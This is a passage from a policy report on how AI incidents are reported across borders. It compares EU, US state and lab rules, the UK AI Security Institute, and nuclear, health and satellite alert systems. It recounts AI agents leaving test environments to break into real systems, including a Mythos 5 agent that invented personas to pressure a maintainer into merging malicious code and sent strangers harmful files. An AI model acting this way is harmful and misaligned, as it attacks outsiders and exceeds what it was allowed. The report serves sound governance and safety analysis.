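| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate public-safety authority if people are in imminent danger | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
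| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", which in most cases means confirmed harm | A safety incident |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Gomez and colleagues note that in California the theft of a model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The statute sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The only trigger that requires no confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls. The agent in the invented case hid nothing from its developer, so it would not meet that test.

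Neither state conducts diplomacy for the United States, so a report to either is at best the first step on the home route. California's statute allows the office to forward reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. A state official who read about an American AI agent in a Chinese power station could tell the federal government but would have no duty to.

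European law allows reports to go abroad. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, in the copy published by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, the Commission and member states "may exchange" confidential information with regulators in other countries where necessary, if the two sides have an agreement that protects it. The article also preserves officials' existing rights and duties to spread warnings across borders, but it does not require them to warn anyone outside the EU. Negotiating a confidentiality agreement would take much longer than an emergency would allow.

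Apart from its clause on fundamental rights, the Act's definition of a serious incident is not limited to events in Europe. Read literally, the Act would require a lab that caused a deadly accident in Brazil with a model it also sells in France to tell the EU. The EU could then know about the accident before Brazil did, and could choose not to share the news.

### Everywhere else

Australia had no such duty in force in September 2026. In an August 2026 preprint, Schwab and colleagues looked at twenty "middle powers", jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers. The twenty include the EU itself, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. Outside the EU, they found no binding rule in force that required a model's provider to report serious AI incidents.

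Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. France and Germany relied on EU law, and the other eight, among them Canada, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, had no reporting duty at all. Australia had 45 provisions on general-purpose AI across the four areas studied, but only two concerned incident reporting, and neither bound OpenAI.

The survey leaves out the United States and China, so it does not count SB 53 or any Chinese rule. It also covers only rules directed at AI, and a country's general law on cyberattacks might still apply to a lab whose agent broke into a server there. But general laws require reports only of the events they were written to cover, so a serious AI incident that involves no personal data, service outage or suspicious payment may not trigger any existing duty to report.

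Some of the weaker rules contain useful ideas. South Korea's financial supervisor asks companies to report at once if an AI incident threatens or may threaten the wider financial system, which is an earlier trigger than the EU's. But the guidance is voluntary and covers only financial firms. India's cyber-emergency agency sets a six-hour deadline for reporting incidents, including attacks carried out with AI. Rival states would need to warn each other about that quickly.

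*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report on 24 countries, reaches a similar conclusion. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China, produced it with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent as well as British and other foreign researchers. The report finds that fewer than 30 per cent of the countries, so at most seven, have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that there are clear gaps in the exchange of risk information across borders. Chinese companies helped to write the report, which recommends better incident reporting, but this does not mean they would accept a foreign regulator's deadline.

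### What the companies allow themselves to do

Where no law applies, a lab's own policies determine whom it may tell. The published policies mostly concern dangerous users, but they have already had consequences in another country. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended the account of a user who had been discussing gun violence with its chatbot, but did not tell the police. The following February the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In September 2026 a woman in Florida told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office. Anthropic contacted the authorities, and the police arrested her.

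*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) recounts both cases and compares 27 public documents from six American companies. OpenAI and Microsoft say they may refer cases to law enforcement. Anthropic's and Meta's lists of possible recipients also include governments. Google and xAI reserve a right to disclose information but don't specify who would receive it. In the wording Cheon and colleagues summarise, no company distinguishes between authorities at home and abroad. A lab could therefore contact a foreign police force without breaking its published policy, but foreign governments cannot rely on being contacted.

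The conditions for reporting also vary. OpenAI's notice on referrals limits them to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and trained staff review each case first. The notice would rarely cover an intrusion that endangered nobody, although OpenAI's privacy policy allows broader sharing. Anthropic's terms cover serious harm to people or property and leave the decision to the company's "sole discretion". Microsoft may report crimes against itself, its employees or its customers, which could be useful when someone's AI agent attacks a cloud customer.

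These rules matter less when the lab itself is running the agent. The Medicare agent was doing OpenAI's research, so OpenAI could have described its actions without disclosing a customer's conversation. If a customer had been running the agent, OpenAI would have had to decide how much of the customer's data to show a foreign state. Cheon and colleagues would limit the disclosure to what is necessary to prevent the danger, and would require a person to review each case first.

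### The Medicare dates under a five-day deadline

If the Medicare portal had belonged to a Portuguese health agency and everyone had accepted the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI's first report would have been due by 16 August. OpenAI discovered the break-in on 11 August, nine days after the Commission gained its enforcement powers. The real email reached Canberra on 10 September, 25 days after that deadline. If officials had received a report on 16 August and moved at the speed they actually did, the public would have heard at the end of August instead of on 24 September.

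The duty would not have shortened the 53 days before the discovery, because the deadline runs from the day a company learns that its model was involved. A lab that is slow to review its records therefore has longer to report. A reporting deadline needs to come with a duty to monitor agents while they run. Otherwise, the companies that monitor most carefully will find, and have to report, the most incidents.

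The report would also have gone to the wrong place. The Code requires signatories to tell the AI Office and, "as applicable", national authorities, but its commitment on incidents does not require them to tell the victim. The health agency would have kept running a server with a known flaw until an official in Brussels or Lisbon told it. OpenAI could have recommended in its report that officials alert the agency, since the Code asks for recommendations to the authorities, but telephoning the agency as well would have been quicker.

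The Code would have improved OpenAI's email. A report that began with the dates, the victim and the chain of events would have been much harder to mistake for a routine tip. The updates might have helped too, because a list of what OpenAI had not yet checked would have given Marles, the deputy prime minister, reason to be more careful when he called contact between OpenAI's agents and three other Australian bodies normal.

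But OpenAI could reasonably have argued that it didn't have to report the breach. Nobody died or fell ill, the portal kept working, and OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read patient records. None of the Act's four outcomes clearly fits, so OpenAI's lawyers would have had to decide whether the breach was "serious" under the Code. Australia's planned law could avoid this uncertainty by making any unauthorised entry by a developer's agent reportable, whether or not it caused harm.

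### Objections

One complaint is that companies will have to report the same event several times. Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires makers of "high-risk" systems, such as some medical software, to report incidents. The European Commission's draft guidance on that duty, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), does not cover Article 55. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins advise companies subject to both articles to align their reporting where they can. If a patient died after a hospital relied on software built on an American model, the software maker and the American lab could each have to report the death. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, reduced the confusion a little. According to Schwab and colleagues, some providers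 who would have reported high-risk incidents through member states now report directly to the AI Office.

Two accounts of one death can be useful because officials can compare them. It is harder to justify making one lab describe the same event to several governments. A serious accident in 2027 could oblige an American lab to report to California within 24 hours, New York within 72 hours and the EU within five days, in addition to whatever the White House requires. A common form would remove much of this work. The Commission says it wants its incident monitoring to match the reporting framework of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wherever possible. Even with a common form, the same fault in two labs' models could go unnoticed, as Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied that was responsible for reading reports from different companies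 together.

Companies also worry about giving their secrets to a foreign regulator. The first report should not reveal much, but the root-cause analysis must include the inputs that led to the failure and any ways around the model's safeguards. For a cyberattack, that could amount to instructions for repeating it. Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality* requires the Commission and national regulators to protect trade secrets and source code, but that duty doesn't stop a spy from breaking into the regulator's files. The AI Office could reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive material on the company's premises, and by asking for it only after officials have dealt with the immediate danger.

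The hardest objection is that a company's home government might forbid it to report. The Code lets a company redact its report only as far as other EU law requires, so an American secrecy order would not be a valid reason to leave something out. The American government might want to keep an incident quiet while it investigated, particularly if the agent had found a weakness that American intelligence could use. It might also treat a detailed description of a model's hacking methods as an export that needs permission. In either case, the company would have to risk a European fine or punishment at home.

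Such conflicts should be rare, because five days is long enough for a lab to call the US government first and for American officials to warn their European counterparts themselves. The deadline might even help the lab, which could tell a hesitant official that it had to report to the Commission within days. A problem would arise if the US government wanted the lab to stay silent for weeks. The Code allows late reports in "exceptional circumstances" but does not define them, so the lab would have to miss the deadline before it learned whether the Commission accepted an American order as an excuse.

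## The UK AI Security Institute's direct working relations with American labs

Britain has no equivalent of the European law that obliges American labs to report incidents, but its AI Security Institute (AISI) is in touch with those labs every day. The government set up AISI, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in November 2023. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI had about 100 employees from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and that they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested.

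### What the labs give AISI

Under voluntary agreements, the big developers let AISI test their models before release, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Unlike ordinary customers, AISI can also switch off a model's cyber classifiers, the filters that stop it from helping with hacking, to see what it can do without them.

OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in September 2026. Anthropic gave the institute an early version of its Mythos model, and in April AISI reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to Google, gave AISI early access to Gemini 3 and has a separate joint research agreement with the institute. By October AISI was also testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

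AISI has no legal power to demand any of this. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes it as relying on the labs' goodwill.

The two sides' past conduct gives some idea of what each may tell others. AISI publishes some of its results, but the British government keeps much else private. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a member of parliament asked which labs had given AISI early access to their latest models, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary". In November 2024 AISI and CAISI's predecessor published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they had tested before its release. In May 2026 AISI agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart.

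Sharing research is easier than sharing news of an accident, because AISI's test results are partly its own work, while the logs of an accident belong to the lab, which would want to decide which governments see them. AISI and the labs could settle part of this in advance by listing the facts that AISI may pass to any affected government without asking the lab, such as the time of the incident, the addresses the agent used, and whether the agent has stopped.

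### The July test

In July 2026 AISI had to warn the labs about their own models. On 25 July it began a test in which agents had to break into simulated computer networks and find a hidden piece of data. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models and two networks. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the cyber classifiers.

Four days earlier, OpenAI had admitted that its agents broke into Hugging Face during one of its own tests. AISI still went ahead with open internet access, and has since conceded that it did not reconsider that risk quickly enough as models improved.

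Agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. These rates are a poor guide to how often either model would do it again, because the runs influenced each other. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts that it had left behind.

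That agent, running on Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project on GitHub. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. It also sent strangers files and messages to try to get them to run harmful code. One person who suspected a trap opened the code in a sealed environment. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it says only human vigilance prevented it in several cases.

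The agents were trying to finish their task. In some runs, AISI had set the task up incorrectly, so it seemed impossible to solve without going outside the simulated network. But agents sometimes went outside it even when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone. It is still unclear when the main agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

A government investigating a complaint from the maintainer could easily have taken this for an intelligence operation. The code came from computers run by a British government body that works with the country's security agencies, and the sender used false names and a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. If the project had been Chinese, Beijing would have had stronger grounds for suspicion than in the invented case, where the intruder came from a company's rented computers. If the maintainer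 had accepted the code, it could have spread to users of the software in any country, and AISI would not have known whom to contact.

### Whom AISI told, and when

AISI's security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of Tuesday 28 July, up to three days after the first actions. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. According to OpenAI (2026), AISI told the company on Monday 3 August, six days after the alert. AISI published its account the next day.

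Before publishing, AISI also told GitHub, which helped it remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had dealt with. AISI contacted other affected people too, but gives no dates for any of these steps. Neither AISI's account nor Anthropic's gives the date Anthropic heard. AISI doesn't mention telling CAISI or any other American agency, although it may have done so privately.

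AISI's six-day delay was much shorter than the 29 days OpenAI took to email Canberra after writing up the Medicare break-in. Part of it is understandable, because AISI first noticed the Mythos 5 agent and had to read through the other runs to learn that an OpenAI model was involved. But other outside testers were having similar problems. On 29 July the security company Irregular told OpenAI that its models had reached the public internet during a test and broken into a real website. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three intrusions by its own models. If AISI had told all the labs on 28 July that an agent with open internet access had begun attacking strangers, they could have paused similar tests that day, before anyone knew the cause.

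The episode also shows the advantage of an institute that works with several labs. GPT-5.6 Sol used a GitHub access token, a kind of password, that "another lab's agent" had left in public. OpenAI does not name the other lab, but the agent was almost certainly running on Mythos 5. Anthropic and OpenAI would have struggled to make this connection from their own records, but AISI had the logs of both agents. Schwab and colleagues found that nobody was assigned to read different companies' reports together. AISI was doing something close to that job, but only because it was running both models itself.

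In response, OpenAI promised clearer procedures for reporting incidents during outside tests and said it would bring together national AI institutes, independent testers and other labs to improve their shared practices. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to accept the conditions listed in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers should normally work without internet access, check that each task can be solved, tell the model what is off limits, and watch the runs live. If an agent oversteps, the monitoring system should alert a person and end the run. The list does not say how soon testers must tell Anthropic about an incident, which is surprising because that was one of the main questions in the recent one.

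AISI and Anthropic later separately studied why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. AISI (2026) published its findings on 23 October, 87 days after the alert. Two independent studies of the same event would be valuable to a suspicious government, but a crisis would be over, or much worse, long before they came out.

### Whether an institute could help in a crisis

If an American lab's agent broke into a Chinese power company, an institute such as AISI could pass the first warning to Beijing or check the lab's account afterwards. It is much better prepared to check the account.

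AISI's staff can read an agent's logs and judge whether they fit an escaped test. If they had tested the model before, they would know how it tends to behave and might be able to rerun the incident. They have a much larger budget than their American colleagues at CAISI, which seems to have been renamed. The Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (WSOC-TV, 2026) calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

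AISI's other advantage is that it already knows the people it would need to call. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it was in "daily conversation" with companies including Anthropic. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, also spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on a Saturday in late November, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. An engineer who had worked with AISI for two years would already know whom to contact, whereas OpenAI had to look up a public email address in Australia.

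But AISI has no clear mandate for emergencies. In March 2026 Narayan told parliament that the government had set it up "to deepen our understanding of frontier AI risks", as Parallel Parliament records. This research role does not make AISI responsible for receiving warnings from a foreign company or passing them to a third country. AISI also cannot order a lab to hand over its logs. Governments can also forget to involve such institutes. Australia's institute learned of the Medicare break-in nine days after OpenAI's email.

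Under Australia's planned law, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the new regulator would enforce the duty to report, and the institute would supply technical expertise. A similar division would suit Britain. An office staffed at all hours would take the call, and AISI would help it understand what the lab was reporting.

### Access that Washington can interrupt

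AISI's access to American models proved unreliable on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the institute. The Financial Times described this as the first time a lab had kept a major model from AISI before launch, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. De Zoete said Anthropic had made it clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model.

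Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them. ITPro's summary of that report, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, quotes a senior American official as saying this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". AISI had nonetheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so either the American tests had finished in time or officials did not apply the policy consistently. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the White House wanted time to secure American systems first.

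The White House reversed its position in October after lobbying by Narayan, according to a Telegraph report cited by LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, but said that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In June, Washington had temporarily cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models.

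The White House had interrupted a close ally's access in peacetime with, by these accounts, only a request. In a crisis with China it would have more reason to control what left the country, and a lab would find it harder to refuse. AISI could not rerun the incident without access to the model, and Chinese officials would know that this access depended on the American government.

Still, a lab that withholds a model may be willing to share its logs. American officials who don't want a British agency to have a powerful hacking tool might want that agency to confirm that an intrusion was an accident. The September dispute is therefore a reason to get Washington to promise in advance not to silence the labs, though it doesn't prove that Washington would do so.

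Some in Washington may also dislike foreign institutes playing a larger part. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argues that the United States increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. TNW infers that a British-led group of institutes relying on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Washington could then see AISI as interfering while Beijing sees it as working for the United States.

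### The international network and China

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that ten other countries have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. An international network connects these institutes. China was not a member when the network first met in November 2024. The members then were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

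The network could help after an accident like the one AISI narrowly avoided. If malicious code had spread through a public software project, technicians in ten places could have started looking for it on the same day. The network would help much less with a warning from Washington to Beijing, because most of its members are American allies and a Chinese official would have no colleague in it to ask whether the lab's logs looked genuine.

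Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China. Burnham wants Britain to be an "honest broker" on AI, and on 30 November he offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He also plans to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an agreement in 2027 that would, among other things, have developers report incidents quickly. China is a member of the G20, so this is a more promising place than the network to ask whether Beijing would accept a technical finding from London.

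Beijing would probably find it easier to trust a finding if a Chinese laboratory had read the logs with AISI, because Chinese officials would not have to rely on a British agency's word. The American lab would have to agree to show its agent's instructions to Chinese engineers, and Washington would have to let it. Neither is likely during a crisis unless the lab and Washington have settled the terms beforehand.

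AISI also cannot be the third party for an incident it caused. After the July test, it asked METR for an independent review, which was a sensible choice for a British institute investigating its own mistake with American models. But METR is American, and if the malicious code had reached Chinese computers, Beijing would have wanted a different reviewer.

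## Where nuclear, disease and satellite alerts place the operator

AI developers have no settled place in any international warning system. In fields where governments have exchanged alerts for decades, they have had to decide what role to give the private parties who see trouble first. A nuclear operator warns its own government, which warns other countries. A doctor can contact an international body without going through a ministry. A satellite company may talk to anyone, but its government is responsible for the company's actions.

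### The nuclear operator reports at home

On 28 April 1986, radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear power station in Sweden. A reactor at Chernobyl, more than 1,000 kilometres away, had exploded two days earlier, and the Soviet government had not warned its neighbours. It admitted the accident that evening, after Swedish diplomats asked about it.

Five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which oversees civilian nuclear energy, adopted a treaty to make such warnings compulsory. China signed it the same day. The treaty now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

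The IAEA's *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) covers accidents whose radiation may endanger people in another state. This includes accidents at a private company's reactor, because the text extends to "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control", but only the state has a duty to warn. It must "forthwith" tell the IAEA, and the countries that the accident may physically affect, what happened, when and where. It can reach those countries directly or through the IAEA. It must then promptly send details such as the "assumed or established cause", the weather and the expected course of the release, as far as it has them, and keep them up to date. Every government also names a contact point available at all hours.

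The convention sets no deadline in hours and gives the plant's operator no role in the warning. National law covers both. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets deadlines by which operators must call the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

| What has happened at the plant | Deadline for telling the NRC |
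|---|---|
| The operator has declared an emergency | Straight after telling state or local agencies, and within 1 hour of the declaration |
| The operator has departed from the plant's technical limits, as the rules allow in an emergency | 1 hour |
| The limits have forced a shutdown, or the operator plans a news release or is telling another government agency about a safety matter | 4 hours |
| The plant's condition has seriously worsened, or a fault could have disabled a vital safety function | 8 hours |

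Ortega's proposal for AI incidents gives the range of nuclear deadlines as 1 to 24 hours and uses it to support a 24-hour deadline for AI companies. The longest deadline in the reactor rule in force in July 2026 is eight hours, which would justify a shorter one. A 24-hour deadline appears in a separate set of rules, reproduced by FindLaw, for plants that process nuclear material.

Several parts of this arrangement would suit AI. A nuclear operator does not have to decide during an event what counts as an emergency, because the NRC has already approved a plan that sorts emergencies into classes. Ortega proposes an equivalent for AI called a "national security case", a structured argument that a model is safe to release. The company would write it in advance and then report any event that weakened one of its claims. Ortega concedes that companies would be tempted to claim as little as possible,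 and suggests that a government agency review each case before release.

Reactor operators must also report faults that did no damage. Ortega cites a Connecticut plant that told the NRC in 2024 that a secondary containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown. A comparable AI event would be an agent that gets out of its test environment but affects nothing outside it. Reactor operators must also report events they discover late, if these happened within the previous three years. After the first call, they must immediately pass on any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". AI developers often don't know why a model did something, but they tend to treat this as a reason to wait before reporting.

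If AI developers had been under a rule like the four-hour rule about other agencies, OpenAI would have had to tell an American regulator about the Medicare case at about the same time as it emailed the Australian government, and the two governments could have spoken that day.

The NRC wants immediate reports because it may have to act to protect the public and because it needs accurate information when the public is alarmed. A foreign government's alarm would be a third reason. If the NRC asks, the operator must keep a line to its operations centre open throughout the event. In serious emergencies, the operator must also switch on a direct data feed from the plant within an hour. If American officials had a similar feed from a lab's test systems, they could answer many of Beijing's questions without going back to the lab each time. The feed should cover only the lab's own tests, since a general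 one would also give the government the conversations of the lab's customers.

The nuclear system also has supports that AI lacks. A reactor stays in one place and needs a licence, and since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 the NRC has stationed inspectors at every plant. No AI developer needs a federal licence to train a model. Choosing whom to warn is harder after an AI incident. A government can work out from the wind which countries a radioactive cloud will reach, but the only record of where an AI agent went may be network addresses in the lab's logs. In that case, Washington would need those addresses from the lab before it could notify the affected states "forthwith".

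### Fukushima and the doubting governments

Japan reported the Fukushima accident in 2011, but other governments doubted what it told them. The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March had wrecked a plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Japanese officials depended on TEPCO for news from the site, but TEPCO had lost many of its instruments when the power failed. Within days Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's head and a former Japanese diplomat, was publicly asking for faster and more detailed information, and he flew to Tokyo to press for it.

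The US made its own assessment, and on 16 March the NRC advised US citizens to leave the area within 50 miles (80 kilometres) of the plant. Japan had evacuated people within 20 kilometres and told those between 20 and 30 kilometres to stay indoors. The same day the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told Congress that a pool holding used fuel at the fourth reactor had no water left, which could have led to a much larger release. The Japanese side denied this, and later inspections showed that the pool had never run dry.

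The Americans had good reason to be suspicious of TEPCO, even though they were wrong about the pool. The company did not publicly describe the damage as a meltdown until May. In 2016 it admitted that its own manual would have justified the word within days of the accident, and an inquiry found that its president had given instructions not to use it. An AI developer would be similarly tempted to avoid a phrase like "loss of control". A yes-or-no question about whether the agent left its test environment would make such avoidance harder than a request for a description.

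At Fukushima, those who doubted TEPCO, the plant's operator, could also take their own measurements. American aircraft carrying radiation detectors flew over the region from 17 March, and the American and Japanese governments later surveyed it together. They could therefore agree on a map of the radiation even if they disagreed about TEPCO's honesty.

Beijing would have no equivalent of these flights if an American AI agent entered a Chinese power company's systems. Chinese officials could examine the company's records, but those would not show what the agent had been told to do or where else it had gone. If they assumed the worst, as Jaczko did about the pool, they might have no way to find out that they were wrong. Jaczko's mistake probably made some Americans leave home unnecessarily, but the same mistake about a rival's intrusion could lead to a counter-attack.

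### Anyone can alert the World Health Organization

Under the International Health Regulations, which have 197 parties, alerts start with states, much as they do under the nuclear convention. Each government assesses unusual outbreaks on its territory and notifies the World Health Organization (WHO) of any that may become an international emergency. Every country has a national focal point that collects information from hospitals and other bodies and that WHO can reach at all times.

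Under Article 9, WHO may also consider reports from sources other than governments, such as a doctor, a laboratory, a newspaper or a charity. WHO assesses the report and takes it to the government of the country where the outbreak is said to be happening. It must try to get the report verified under Article 10 before acting on it. The source needs nobody's permission to report, and the government cannot stop WHO from asking about the report.

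| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A government notifies WHO of an event on its own territory that may be an international emergency | 24 hours after assessing it |
| A government tells WHO about a danger in another country, shown for example by an infected traveller | 24 hours after receiving the evidence, as far as practicable |
| A government answers WHO's request to verify an unofficial report, or at least acknowledges it, and sends what it knows | 24 hours |
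| WHO's head and the government try to agree on whether the event is an international emergency | 48 hours, after which an expert committee advises and WHO's head decides |

WHO also offers to help the government assess the outbreak. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries.

COVID-19 tested this procedure. On 31 December 2019 WHO staff found reports of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on the city health commission's website and on ProMED, an outbreak alert service run by a scientific society. By WHO's own timeline, it asked China for verification on 1 January and received information on 3 January. The reply came later than the regulations allow, and how open China was in the following weeks is still disputed. But WHO was able to ask without waiting for a formal notification.

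This is the most useful of the older systems for an incident that a home government doesn't know about or would prefer to hide. Suppose an international body could ask governments such questions about AI. A security company that noticed a strange intrusion, or an engineer whose employer was withholding the news, could tell the body, which would ask Washington whether an American model was involved. Washington would have a day to answer. The question would be easier to answer than an accusation from Beijing, because the body would be asking for facts and would ask any other government in the same way.

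The duty to report dangers in other countries would help with a different gap. Under the American description of the US–China channel, each side warns about its own models, so the channel doesn't cover a company that learns of an incident involving the other side's model. A 24-hour rule like the one for infected travellers would cover that case. If an American lab found Chinese data arriving from a Chinese model, it would tell Washington, which would pass the news on.

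The regulations also call for information on any unusual event "irrespective of origin or source", so a government can report an outbreak without saying whether it came from an animal, a laboratory or an attacker. A warning about an AI incident likewise needs to be separate from an explanation of the incident's cause.

Several things would have to change before the procedure could work for AI, beginning with which government is questioned. WHO questions the country where the outbreak is happening, because that country's doctors know most. In the invented case of the escaped agent, the harm is in China, the computers are in Ireland and the people who know most about the agent are in San Francisco, so the victim's government would know least. An AI version would have to question the government of the developer's country, and perhaps the cloud provider's as well.

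The deadlines are also too long for AI incidents. A one-day wait for a reply does limited harm when a virus takes days to pass through a city, but an AI agent can enter and leave a network in minutes, and a government deciding whether it is under attack will want an answer the same morning. The body could shorten the wait by asking a narrower question, such as whether any American AI lab had reported an escape in the past 48 hours.

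People who report AI accidents to an international body would need better protection than WHO gives its sources. WHO has to share an unofficial report with governments, and may keep the source secret only where this is "duly justified". An employee who told a foreign-based body about an American lab's accident would risk losing their job and might face prosecution. WHO is more discreet with reports from governments, which it generally does not pass to other states until the event meets certain conditions, such as confirmed international spread. This gives a government some reason to report before somebody else does, and an AI body could use the same incentive.

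No such body exists for AI, and one would need the United States' acceptance. The United States was among eleven countries that rejected the most recent amendments to the health regulations, apparently because it saw them as interfering with its sovereignty, and in January 2025 it gave notice that it was leaving WHO. Even a small AI institution that could ask the US government awkward questions about American companies would probably meet the same objection.

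### The state answers for the satellite company

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for their national activities in space, including the activities of private companies, which states must authorise and supervise. A company can therefore cause a diplomatic dispute even if its government has done nothing.

The South China Morning Post's *SpaceX Starlink satellites twice came too close, China tells UN chief* describes two encounters in 2021 between China's new space station, which was orbiting at about 390 kilometres, and Starlink internet satellites run by the American company SpaceX. Between mid-May and late June, Starlink-1095 came down from 555 kilometres to about 382, and the station moved out of its way on 1 July. The station moved again on 21 October to avoid Starlink-2305, which kept changing its orbit according to what Beijing called an "unknown"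 manoeuvre strategy.

China complained to the UN secretary-general in a diplomatic note dated 3 December 2021, five months after the first encounter and six weeks after the second. The note, published by the United Nations as *Information furnished in conformity with the Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities* (2021), relied on Article V of the treaty, which requires states to report dangers to astronauts. The French version on the United Nations website names SpaceX, but the complaint was against the United States. China said that members of the treaty were responsible for what their non-government entities did, according to Asia Financial, and a foreign ministry spokesman accused Washington of ignoring its obligations.

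The United States replied eight weeks later, in the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 28 January 2022 from the Permanent Mission* (2022). The South China Morning Post's *SpaceX satellites' encounters with Chinese space station were not emergencies, US says* quotes its main argument, that the encounters had not met the "established emergency collision criteria" and so emergency notifications "were not warranted". The article also reports that the Americans said they knew of no attempt by China to contact the US Space Command, the satellites' operators or anyone else in the United States before it wrote to the UN. In February a Chinese spokesman said that Chinese authorities had emailed the American side several times after the encounters and received no reply.

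Either the emails never reached anyone who could act on them, or one of the governments was wrong. Something similar happened to OpenAI's message to Canberra. Both cases suggest that governments should test a contact address before they need it.

The disagreement over the threshold is harder to fix. The United States applied criteria that it considered established, while China judged the encounters on the basis that it had people on board. Both positions were reasonable, which is why an agreed threshold matters. If Washington decided alone which AI incidents deserved a warning, it could tell Beijing in good faith that a forty-minute intrusion into a power company had not qualified.

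Direct contacts have since become a little more common. In October 2025 Alvin Drew, then NASA's head of space sustainability, told a congress in Sydney that China's space agency had contacted NASA about a possible collision, which he described as a first. The Chinese agency had suggested that the American satellite stay on course while the Chinese one moved. That message fits in two sentences, and an incident channel for AI could aim for messages as plain.

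Communication between the companies was less orderly. In December 2025 Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX vice-president, complained on social media that a satellite from a Chinese commercial launch had passed about 200 metres from a Starlink satellite, and that as far as he knew nobody had coordinated the launch with other operators. CAS Space, which carried out the launch, replied publicly that it was looking into the details and would coordinate with satellite operators. A few weeks later Nicolls announced that SpaceX would lower about 4,400 satellites during 2026 and was coordinating the move with other operators, regulators and the US Space Command. Publishing plans in advance is a good way to address complaints that an operator's manoeuvre strategy is unknown.

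Beijing continued to hold Washington responsible. On 29 December 2025 (Webull, 2025), members of the UN Security Council met informally to discuss satellites in low orbit. The Chinese representative again raised the 2021 encounters, according to China in Space's *China Lodges Informal Complaint Against Starlink, U.S. Commercial Satellite Constellations*. Business Remarks' *China Flags National Security Concerns Over Starlink Satellites* quotes the representative as saying that when commercial space activity impedes others' peaceful use of space, the country concerned "bears jurisdictional responsibility".

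Under a similar rule, Chinese officials who received a direct warning from an AI lab would no longer have to guess whether it committed Washington to anything, because the United States would be answerable for the agent in any case. Washington would then have a strong reason to make labs report quickly, since it would otherwise be answering for events it knew nothing about. Beijing could also demand an explanation or compensation without claiming that the US government had ordered the intrusion.

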